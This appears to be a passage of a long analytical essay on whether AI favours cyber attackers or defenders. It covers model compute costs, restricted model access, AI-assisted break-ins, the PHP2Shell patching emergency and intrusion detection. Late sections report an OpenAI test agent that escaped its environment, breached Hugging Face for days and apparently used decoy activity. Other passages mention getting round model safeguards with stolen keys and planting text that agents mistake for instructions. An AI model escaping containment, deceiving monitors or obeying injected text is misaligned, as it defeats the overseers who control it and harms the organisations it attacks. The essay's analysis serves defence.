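If AI can replace specialists, either side can buy what it used to get only through training. This ought to favour the richer side, though CNAS gives a reason to doubt it. The strongest AI models need much more computing power than older automated security tools did, particularly when they run for a long time on a hard problem. Defenders may not be able to afford to use such models across their whole attack surface, while an attacker can still afford to use one on a small part of it.

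The planning agents in one ARTEX intrusion read 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $140 or $4,200 at the two invented prices used earlier. As a rough guide, suppose that a thorough check of one system takes as much reading. The company with 2,000 systems and a $4 million security budget would then face these bills:

| Price per million tokens | One system | All 2,000 systems | Share of the security budget |
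|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $140 | $280,000 | 7% |
| $3.00 | $4,200 | $8.4 million | 210% |

The company pays 2,000 times as much as an attacker who picks one system, whatever the price per system, but the price determines whether the company can afford to check everything. At ten cents it can, but at three dollars it has to leave more than half of its systems unchecked even if it spends its whole budget on checking.

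Most known attackers have not needed the expensive models so far. Attackers who use ARTEX most often choose DeepSeek's cheaper models, and a defender can run those models on the same systems and find many of the same weaknesses. CNAS's argument is therefore weak at present when applied to ordinary crime.

The case that money favours attackers is stronger for difficult targets, because UK AISI's tests suggest that attackers get further the more computing they buy. A state service that wants one ministry's files could spend heavily on attacking it, and the ministry would not know which of its systems to spend as much on defending. Price also doesn't deter attackers who run models on stolen access keys.

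To limit the cost, defenders can concentrate their spending on the systems that matter most or that face the internet. Many of the 2,000 systems probably run copies of the same software, so the company does not have to examine each one from scratch. A software maker can also examine its product once on behalf of every customer, but it can't check the configurations, which differ from company to company.

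CNAS also points out that errors do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A defender whose AI wrongly shuts down a payment system has caused the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can just try again. Cheap models may add to the defender's burden if they raise more false alarms, which skilled staff have to check.

### How long a head start lasts

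AI companies can also give defenders a strong model before attackers have one as good. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with a preview of Mythos, a model it said could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Through Project Glasswing, it restricted the preview to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Firms of this size make products that millions of people use, so when they find and fix a flaw early, they also protect customers who would never qualify for the programme.

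The restriction did not hold completely. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of an online forum accessed the model with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They located it using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor.

Defenders can also lose access to the strongest models. In June 2026, about a week after Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public, the Trump administration moved to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that worries about Chinese access to Mythos were part of the reason. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief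 who organised the letter, said the decision set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Open-weight models don't carry this risk, because no government or company can take them back from the defenders and attackers who have downloaded them.

Attackers who want a model that nobody monitors have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. During that time, defenders have to search their software with the stronger model, confirm what it reports, write patches and get them installed. Any flaw they have found but not fixed by then is still open to attack.

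Two hundred days is a short time to find a flaw, fix it and install the patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the makers 90 days to release a fix, with an occasional extension. Murphy and Stone report that the makers release a fix in time for about 97% of the flaws. If a maker uses all 90 days, 110 remain for finding the flaw and installing the patch. Many WannaCry victims had still not installed the patch two months after its release. To protect customers that slow, defenders would have to find and confirm the flaw within the first 50 days. A company that took nearly five months to install the patch, as Equifax did with its forgotten application, would be more than a month too late even if the model found the flaw on the first day.

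Each new model may find flaws that the previous one missed, so defenders have to use their head start to find and patch flaws again with every release. Companies that install patches automatically could stay ahead of attackers for as long as the lag lasts, but those that patch once a year gain little from it.

Defenders also have a shorter lead over attackers who are willing to use a closed model, because those attackers only have to wait until it goes on sale. For the Mythos class, that may have been as little as two months after the restricted preview. The seller can refuse dangerous requests and ban accounts, but attackers have repeatedly found ways round such measures or used stolen keys.

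Defenders who rely on having the stronger model would lose that lead at once if attackers stole the model. Yildirim reports that American officials fear Chinese hackers could copy an AI company's secrets and match its models. These defenders therefore depend on how well AI companies protect their own networks.

### Three break-ins at well-funded organisations

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Yildirim adds that the flaws they exploited exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts.

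In October the target was Anthropic. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In a draft report reviewed by the *Washington Post*, it said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic and other companies buy, and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and staff messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral called this a warning to every company in America.

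Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or the weights (the files that make up the models). According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s report, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

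The two companies disagree about what Cathedral achieved and how it behaved. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, and Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the minimum, as good practice requires. Both had reasons to shape the story. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and one of its founders had reportedly taken part in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wants its customers to feel safe. Stamos, who read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation, thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that outside software is a risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

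Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the suppliers' products. The 12 hours therefore leave out much of the effort. The change of target also illustrates how an attacker concentrates effort where defences are weaker, since Anthropic had protected its own software well enough to stop these agents for days.

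But Cathedral was well funded too. It had raised $160 million, about a fifth of what ransomware victims paid worldwide in 2024, and it could work without fear of arrest. The case also shows that money buys some protection, since Anthropic noticed part of the activity and the researchers did not reach the weights. Cathedral says it held back, so it is unknown how far a hostile intruder would have got in the same day.

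The third break-in was in November. The *New York Times* reported on 24 November that hackers had entered a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse publicly available information. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the breach through his own source, who said the exposure was limited. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, relay a similar account that the Associated Press got from an unnamed source. The reports agree that the system was unclassified and that the hackers did not reach classified information. A CIA official told the *Washington Examiner* that the agency had resolved the problem, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026).

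These reports establish that the break-in happened, but the claim that the damage was limited comes from officials who would rather play it down. It was less clear who did it and how. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents, relays an early report in the trade publication Nextgov that linked the attack to ARTEX. The news came 11 days after the FBI warned about the tool.

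By early December officials were more confident. In a second *New York Times* report, as summarised in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), officials said that hackers tied to China were most likely responsible and had used ARTEX. Some officials and experts thought the same hackers had probably also broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. The Chinese Embassy rejected the allegations (Bureau of AI, *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform*). The breach itself is confirmed, but China's involvement and the use of ARTEX are officials' assessments. The *Times* said it was not clear how significant the breaches were.

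Few defenders have more money than the American government, but the hackers reached a part of its network that is unusually hard to protect. Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that such systems have to stay open to the public internet to work. He added that a breach of an unclassified system can still do harm, because an adversary who sees what analysts search for learns what the United States is interested in and what it is missing. As far as anyone has reported, the hackers did not get into the classified networks, which the government guards much more closely.

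Hackers also broke into American agencies long before ARTEX. Murphy and Stone mention a highly damaging attack on the government's personnel office, which investigators blamed partly on weak management and internal politics. So one more such breach is not evidence that the balance has shifted. The number of breaches would be stronger evidence, since officials told the *Times* that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several in quick succession.

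That speed may have drawbacks. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said of attackers who use tools like ARTEX that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), however, Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. If Lin is right, a spy service would use such a tool to take what it can from many lightly guarded systems, and would still need patient, skilled people for the few networks where it hopes to stay hidden for months.

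## Finding flaws first and getting the fixes installed

An exploit fails on a machine whose owner has already removed the flaw, however fast the attacker works. Defenders have a real chance of finding flaws first, because software makers and friendly researchers can search the same code as attackers, with the same AI tools or better ones. But each affected machine stays vulnerable until someone has reported the flaw, written and released a patch, and installed it on that machine. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

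### From discovery to installation

AI has helped both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose argument Martin summarises, argues that attacking suits AI well because an exploit either works or fails. An automated system can therefore try one idea after another and recognise success without a person's help. Defenders can do the same by attacking a copy of their own software.

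The finder then tells the maker privately. AI has made this step harder, because it lets many more people produce reports that look plausible. PHP is a free programming language that runs on some 70% of websites. Between the start of July and mid-October 2026, its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The team, a small group of volunteers and contractors, uses AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause. But a member still has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team decides, as Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.

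Writing a patch is harder than writing an exploit in one respect, because an attacker needs only one way to use the flaw, while the software's maker has to remove it everywhere without breaking anything customers rely on. AI can draft the repair, but people have to agree to release it. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political.

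Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose the new version of the wholesaler's gateway software has one extra line, which rejects any user name longer than 256 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can guess that the old one mishandles long user names, and try sending it one. If the maker publishes only the finished program, they have to compare machine instructions, which takes more skill. The automated attack that Google described in November 2026 began with comparisons of this sort.

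The maker can't do much about this. Attackers can compare versions even if it keeps the details secret, and holding back the patch leaves customers exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) write that people have long assumed there is time to patch once a flaw is known, and that withholding the details keeps attackers from using it. They think AI has made both assumptions wrong.

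Makers of important software therefore often use an embargo. They give the patch in confidence to the companies that supply most users, and everyone releases it at the same hour. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on PHP's security, explains that PHP needs this more than most because the project publishes only source code. Most people get PHP from the makers of Linux operating systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, or in ready-made packages on which others have built further packages. Each supplier has to produce its own patched version before website owners can install the fix.

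The owner then has to decide when to install the patch. AI can list the affected machines and test the patch on a copy. But because a bad patch can cause an outage, Chismon argues that a person has to weigh each such action and answer for it. His agency advises defenders to decide how far to automate an action by considering its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can undo it. By those criteria, an agent could patch the wholesaler's spare laptop unsupervised, but not the accounting program on the last day of the month.

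### What AI has found and repaired

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used its AI Cyber Challenge to test whether software could find and repair flaws on its own. In the final round, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

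Schneier and colleagues say the teams found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. If these were planted flaws, about 70 had been planted and the systems patched about 43 of them. The systems also found and patched unknown flaws in real software, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI's uses in attack and defence.

These results were impressive for the time, but a contest leaves out most of the delays in real-world patching. The teams did not have to persuade colleagues that a patch was safe, coordinate its release with a dozen suppliers or wait for millions of owners to install it.

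The use of AI to find flaws has since grown far beyond the contest. In 2025 the AI company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 flaws to a bug-bounty site within a few months, and VulnCheck's 2026 figures include 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help. AI companies also let the maintainers of widely used free software use their models. During 2026 the PHP Foundation scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which outside security firms audit such software. It also uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red system to check reports and exploits.

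The British government plans to go further with Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services. Chismon's agency is building it, but he says nobody has worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough.

More discoveries mean more patches, which is good for companies whose machines install them automatically but lengthens the queue at a company where one person installs them by hand.

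### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The largest test of this process so far came from two related flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell. Both could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The first involves PHP's memory limit. PHP stops any request that uses too much memory, but if this happens at a particular moment, PHP can leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which gives an attacker a way to take control. On one common kind of server, an attacker could trigger this flaw before any of the website's own code ran, so even carefully written websites were vulnerable. The second flaw lets a request use memory that belonged to an earlier request, after an error at a particular point.

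PHP's developers had seen signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, when one of them was fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. They suspected an exploit was possible but couldn't find one. Every fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

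An AI-assisted audit ended the deadlock. The security firm Calif began work on 30 July 2026 and reported a working exploit twelve days later, on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. These reports showed that the danger was more than theoretical, and the repair became the Foundation's top security priority. The better discovery tool therefore helped to win support for the repair as well as to find the exploit. Even so, the patch came 71 days after Calif's report, about six times as long as Calif had needed to find an exploit.

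The same-day reports are also weak evidence that different searchers find the same flaws, since Calif was working in OpenAI's programme and may have used similar tools. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps the defender. But it is also dangerous until the patch is out, because an attacker with a comparable AI model could have found the flaw during those 71 days.

The team used part of that time to prepare the release. It sent the patch to suppliers under embargo and helped adapt it for some PHP versions that the team no longer supported. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies that the team didn't know. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic prepared rules to block the attack before it reached a website, which would protect some owners who were slow to patch.

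Word of the two flaws got out at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, 23 hours before the patches appeared, when their official catalogue numbers began to circulate online. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first request that looked like an exploit on the company's decoy servers to 21:57 that evening. Amazon, quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), found programs meant to exploit the flaws from about 02:00 the next morning, and over the next six hours saw attempts that seemed to come from several groups.

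Chainguard, a supplier of ready-made software packages, then broke the embargo by publishing patched versions more than six hours early. Dusch criticised this because anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. But if the release was less than seven hours early, the programs that Amazon dated to 02:00 came before it, and the leak had already done its damage.

At least one person seems to have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon found that on 17 October someone had tried to exploit them on one of its decoys, from an address that hid the request's origin. Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

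*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Japanese banks did the same, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). These closures made defence more burdensome before anyone had confirmed a successful attack.

### Why the mass attack did not come

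Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. Cloudflare had counted millions of exploitation attempts by 22 October, but Constantin reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet.

Four days later the total was still close to zero. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of these addresses, 171 had moved from probing to sending attack code. Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

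The clearest successes were on a decoy belonging to Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, where attackers 35 times gained the ability to run commands. A web server runs PHP in processes called workers, each of which handles one request after another. The attack depends on what earlier requests have left in a worker's memory. Karimi deliberately made his decoy easy to attack by giving it only one worker, so all the attacker's requests reached that worker. On a busy website, the attacker's requests land on different workers and other visitors' requests change the memory in between, which helps to explain why the attack failed on other servers.

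For example, if a hypothetical exploit needs three requests to reach the same worker, and a server assigns requests at random among 50 workers, each attempt has a one in 2,500 chance of meeting that condition. That defeats a simple script, but a patient attacker can make thousands of attempts, and a clever one may find a method that doesn't depend on chance. The chief executive of the security firm Trail of Bits says the firm has an exploit that gives complete control of ordinary servers with several workers under load, but the firm has not published it.

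Good preparation also reduced the damage. Whittaker gives much of the credit to the embargo, which let the largest hosting companies protect a great many websites at once. But the embargo can't explain why attackers failed to take over the many servers that were still unpatched. The difficulty of the exploit, which the defenders did nothing to create, is a better explanation, perhaps together with Cloudflare's rules. If the flaw had been as easy to exploit as a skipped password check, the leak would have given attackers most of a day before the public had a patch.

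AI didn't quickly remove the difficulty. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on 26 October that the whole industry had spent barely a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", without any sign of reliable, indiscriminate exploitation. Wiz knew of no public exploit that worked generally, although some of its partners had private ones that worked on various targets. Dusch found that several exploits shown in social media screenshots worked only on a specially altered copy of PHP. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria concluded that "we lucked out", but pointed to research showing that published exploits are a poor guide to what criminals have.

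By the end of October there was evidence of real victims. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, described an apparently AI-assisted Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. The attacker had adapted the exploit to one manufacturer's firewall software, with settings for each version, and combined it with a flaw in Linux. Targeting one product probably made the exploit more reliable, because copies of the same product resemble each other much more than websites do. Dream's account comes from a single company, but it fits the technical explanation well. The flaws were useful to a group prepared to study a particular target but poorly suited to indiscriminate attacks.

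In December, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't show that it overreacted. On 21 October nobody could know how soon a reliable exploit would appear, and Trail of Bits' work suggests that one was possible. Closing a website for a day may have been excessive for a small club, but for a bank it was a small loss compared with the damage a break-in could do.

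Dusch had warned that the same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP's code, and that missing one would mean another release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. A few days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another way to carry out the same kind of attack. Website owners who had promptly installed the October fix therefore had to update again in November.

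### How long the unpatched stay exposed

An organisation's size may have heavily affected how quickly it could respond to PHP2Shell (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The day after the patches were released, Tsai posted a statement from the hosting company DreamHost saying it had applied them across its entire network. After confirming attacks, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release, to install the patches (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Most British businesses have no policy of installing updates within two weeks, and Equifax's forgotten application went unpatched for months.

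These figures come from different years and measure different things: a completed installation, a deadline, a policy and a failure. Even so, they differ so widely that a single average for "defenders" would mean little.

Attackers' speed varies too. VulnCheck's average of 80 days from publication to first known attack covers only flaws that attackers went on to use, and PHP2Shell shows how far a single case can depart from it, since the first known attempt came four days before publication. A simple model with invented patching speeds shows what happens if AI shortens the attackers' delay. Suppose a group of organisations patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every h days. After x days, the share still vulnerable is

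2^(−x/h)

| Time the group takes to patch half its remaining machines | Still vulnerable if the exploit arrives after 80 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost 0% | 3% | 50% |
| 10 days | 0.4% | 71% | 93% |
| 60 days | 40% | 94% | 99% |
| Never patches | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middling group loses most when exploits arrive sooner. It patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every ten days, so it used to be almost fully patched by the time an average attack came. If an exploit arrives after five days, most of its machines are still exposed. The slowest groups were already badly exposed, and the fastest can stay mostly safe unless exploits arrive within a day or so. Ordinary good practice may therefore no longer be enough, even for groups that patch as quickly as before.

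Finding flaws earlier doesn't change any number in the table, because the count of days starts at the patch's public release. An embargo helps because it lets some organisations install the patch before then. Traffic filters also help, because they can protect a machine until its owner patches it.

### Attackers first, defenders later?

Many researchers expect AI to help attackers more at first and defenders more in the end. Guo and colleagues reviewed how AI was being used at each step of attack and defence, and sorted the uses by whether they appeared only in research papers, in a few real cases or on a large scale. They judged that AI had influenced defence less than attack. It was helping to detect threats, but few defenders used it to sort reports of flaws or to fix the flaws. They expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, but thought defenders could eventually gain the advantage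 if they built AI into every stage of their work, designed software to be secure from the start and got early access to strong models.

Their survey dates from 2025, and part of it is already out of date, because the PHP team used AI to sort reports. The gap it describes between finding and repairing flaws has held up better, since people still worked on all of that team's patches.

Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that the most advanced AI could transform both cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. That forecast doesn't settle which side would gain. Chismon, whose agency belongs to one of the alliance's members, argued in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He told organisations to keep improving their security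 by traditional means in the meantime.

Schneier and colleagues speculate that defence might catch up in four overlapping phases. AI would first make people who look for flaws more productive. Companies would then make the search routine and run it at scale. Later, software makers would build the search into production, so that AI finds and repairs most flaws before a product goes on sale. Finally, organisations would patch the software they use without waiting for its maker, which Schneier and colleagues call a self-healing network.

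The main objection to this forecast is that old systems may not get the fixes. PHP2Shell affected PHP versions 5.4 to 8.5, according to OffSeq. The PHP project released finished updates for the four newest lines and repaired source code for three older ones, but nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3. Some owners can upgrade, but others depend on software that an upgrade would break. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office appliances, some of them more than ten years old, whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria thinks these devices are a low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the internet. Dream's report describes what happened to firewalls that strangers could reach.

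A self-healing network would help with some of this. An AI agent could write a patch for a program whose maker has gone out of business, or at least find the old router and recommend unplugging it. But Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear who would make sure such patches were correct and compatible, or who would be liable if they failed. Many devices also accept software only from their manufacturer, and an owner who has forgotten a router is unlikely to have an agent looking after it.

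The problem will not disappear when today's old devices break. Suppose a manufacturer sells the same number of routers every year, supports each for five years, and each lasts fifteen. After fifteen years of sales, two-thirds of its routers in use will be out of support at any time, however good its newest router is. In the model of equal access, an attacker was still almost certain to find a way in even when only one fix in twenty was not installed.

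Repairing flaws before a product goes on sale is the best answer to this objection, because the owner doesn't have to do anything. A router that leaves the factory with very few flaws stays fairly safe after support ends, even if attackers get better tools for finding them. The forecast that defenders will gain in the long run is therefore more convincing for software not yet written than for machines already in use.

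## Noticing and stopping an intrusion in progress

Some intruders will get in however quickly a company patches, because an old router has no patch or an employee gives away a password. But an intruder who controls one unimportant machine still has to reach something valuable, and the defender may notice and stop the attack before then.

### How defenders notice an intruder

Computers can keep logs, which are records of what happens on them. The plumbing-parts wholesaler's gateway can record every log-in, and its file server can record who opened which folder. A monitoring program collects the logs and checks them for suspicious combinations of events, such as one employee logging in from two continents within an hour.

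Companies can also install monitoring software on each laptop and server. It records which programs run and what they connect to, and it can stop a program or cut the machine off from the network. If the wholesaler's accounting program began reading stored passwords, this software would raise an alert.

Some defenders also set out decoys, such as a file of fake passwords. Employees have no reason to use decoys, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and false alarms are few. But decoys don't help against an intruder who never touches one.

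Logs and monitoring software produce many more false alarms, and analysts have to judge which alerts are real. Suppose a company's software examines 100,000 events a day, ten of which come from an intruder. If it flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, the analysts get about 109 alerts, about 100 of which are false. Judging a day's alerts at fifteen minutes each takes more than 27 hours of work, so a real one can wait a long time.

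*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% a year earlier. The other victims heard about it from someone else, often the attacker. Mandiant's median time to discovery, 14 days, may be too low because it excludes undiscovered intrusions.

### A three-hour intrusion on a Friday night

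A defender doesn't have to notice an intruder immediately, but has to act before the intruder reaches the goal. If the attacker needs time T, the defender succeeds when

time to alert + time to judge the alert + time to respond < T

In several of the ConnectWise cases, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, so T is at most 180 minutes. Privileged access is a sensible deadline because an intruder with an administrator's rights can often switch off monitoring and create new accounts. Removing such an intruder may require rebuilding much of the network.

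In an invented example, an intruder logs in to the wholesaler's gateway with a stolen password at 22:00 on a Friday. At 22:20 the intruder scans the internal network, which raises an alert. The wholesaler pays an outside firm to watch its network at night. An analyst at the firm opens the alert at 22:50, decides at 23:20 that it is real, and by 23:35 has locked the account and disconnected the machine, 85 minutes before the intruder would have gained privileged access.

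| Situation (times in minutes) | Time to alert | Time to judge it, including the wait | Time to respond | Total | Attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night watch | 20 | 60 | 15 | 95 | 180 |
| Nobody looks until Monday at 08:00 | 20 | 3,490 | 15 | 3,525 | 180 |
| Night watch, attacker three times as fast | 7 | 60 | 15 | 82 | 60 |
| The same, but AI judges the alert | 7 | 5 | 15 | 27 | 60 |

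The first two rows involve the same monitoring software and the same alert. Without a night watch, the intruder has privileged access for 55 hours before anyone starts work.

In the third row, a faster attacker scans sooner and so also sets off the alert sooner. But the analyst works no faster, so the response comes 22 minutes too late. AI that judges alerts could make up for this. Defenders could save more time by letting AI disconnect machines too, though they hesitate because a mistake could stop the business.

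The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also happened over a weekend. The company published the exact times in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the AI agent took full control of one machine on Saturday evening and was still active about 42 hours later, on Monday afternoon, when the security team cut off its network access. Several monitoring tools had picked up signs of the agent, but nobody had connected those signs or given the alerts high enough priority.

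Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI took a week to discover that the agent it was testing had escaped, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

### Whether noise gives automated attackers away

Maschmeyer bases his case for defence on a distinction between efficiency and effectiveness. He accepts that AI makes attacks more efficient, meaning they take less time and labour. But he sees little evidence, especially for state services, that it makes them more effective, meaning more reliable at getting in, avoiding detection and achieving what their sponsor wanted.

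He reasons that language models tend to reproduce familiar patterns and tools, which well-equipped defenders recognise. They also sometimes invent facts, such as passwords that don't exist. Secret operations against well-defended targets depend on stealth and originality, so a spy service that uses AI to save labour may be more likely to get caught.

He tests this against three cases. Most of the flaws that XBOW reported in 2025 seem to have been fairly basic. The espionage campaign that used Claude relied almost entirely on known tools and failed against most of its targets. In the third case, a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much from the same government. This last comparison is weak because the amount of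 data is a poor indicator of its value or of how hard it was to reach.

In his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Maschmeyer adds that automated attacks are noisy. The agent that broke into Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions, which he thinks were almost certain to alert the victim. He writes that Hugging Face detected it "almost instantly", but the company's timeline doesn't support this. The agent's activity did leave evidence, and an AI system that sorted the company's alerts eventually flagged the intrusion. By then, the agent had entered several internal clusters (groups of linked servers).

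The agent was also slower than its total of 17,600 actions suggests. The total covers four and a half days, including its escape from OpenAI's test environment, so it averaged one action every 22 seconds. People entered commands at about that pace in Unit 42's comparison, although an action and a command may not be the same thing. The agent worked in bursts and didn't need sleep, but a defender who looked only for activity faster than a human's could have missed much of what it did.

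*Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI attack agents, gives the argument some support. The agents left traces that standard monitoring products can recognise, such as attempts to read passwords from a computer's memory. The researchers leave it to future work to measure how often such traces would produce a confident alert or go unnoticed.

A method that fails more often can still get into more targets if attackers can try it many more times. Suppose a team of spies has a 40% chance of getting into a foreign ministry by hand and can try six ministries a year. With AI agents the chance falls to 5%, but the team can try 200. Agents would get the team into about ten ministries a year instead of two or three, but working by hand would still be better if its government wanted one particular ministry's files. Few of the attempts by the group that CrowdStrike tracked are known to have succeeded,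 but those few included two foreign ministries. Maschmeyer's distinction therefore works best for operations against one specific target.

He also recommends exploiting the weaknesses of AI agents. Defenders can build fake systems that use up an agent's computing budget on pointless tasks, or plant text that the agent mistakes for instructions. But AI that defends a network may be vulnerable to the same tricks, so he advises companies to test their own agents too. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from "decoy activity" in the attacker's log, which suggests that the agent may have used simple deception itself.

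### Attackers who are fast or out of sight

Many criminals don't mind being noticed unless it brings a fast response. A thief only has to finish copying the files before the defender responds, and a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. The ARTEX attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure was extremely noisy, but it reached full control in 12 minutes, while the analyst in the invented example took 30 minutes just to open the alert.

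Defenders have also lost the pause of several hours that used to occur when one criminal group handed access to another. Mandiant found a median gap of 22 seconds for 2025, which measures how soon the second group gets access, not the length of the attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such handovers occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

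Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine alerts about malicious software as urgent, because a second group may be about to follow. But analysts who already have more alerts than they can read in a day couldn't do this without more staff, or AI that sorts the alerts reliably.

Other attackers avoid detection by hiding on devices that are hard to monitor. Gateways and routers usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, and Kutscher reports that spies deliberately target these devices. Mandiant cites long-running espionage of this kind as one of the main reasons its median time to discovery rose from 11 days to 14.

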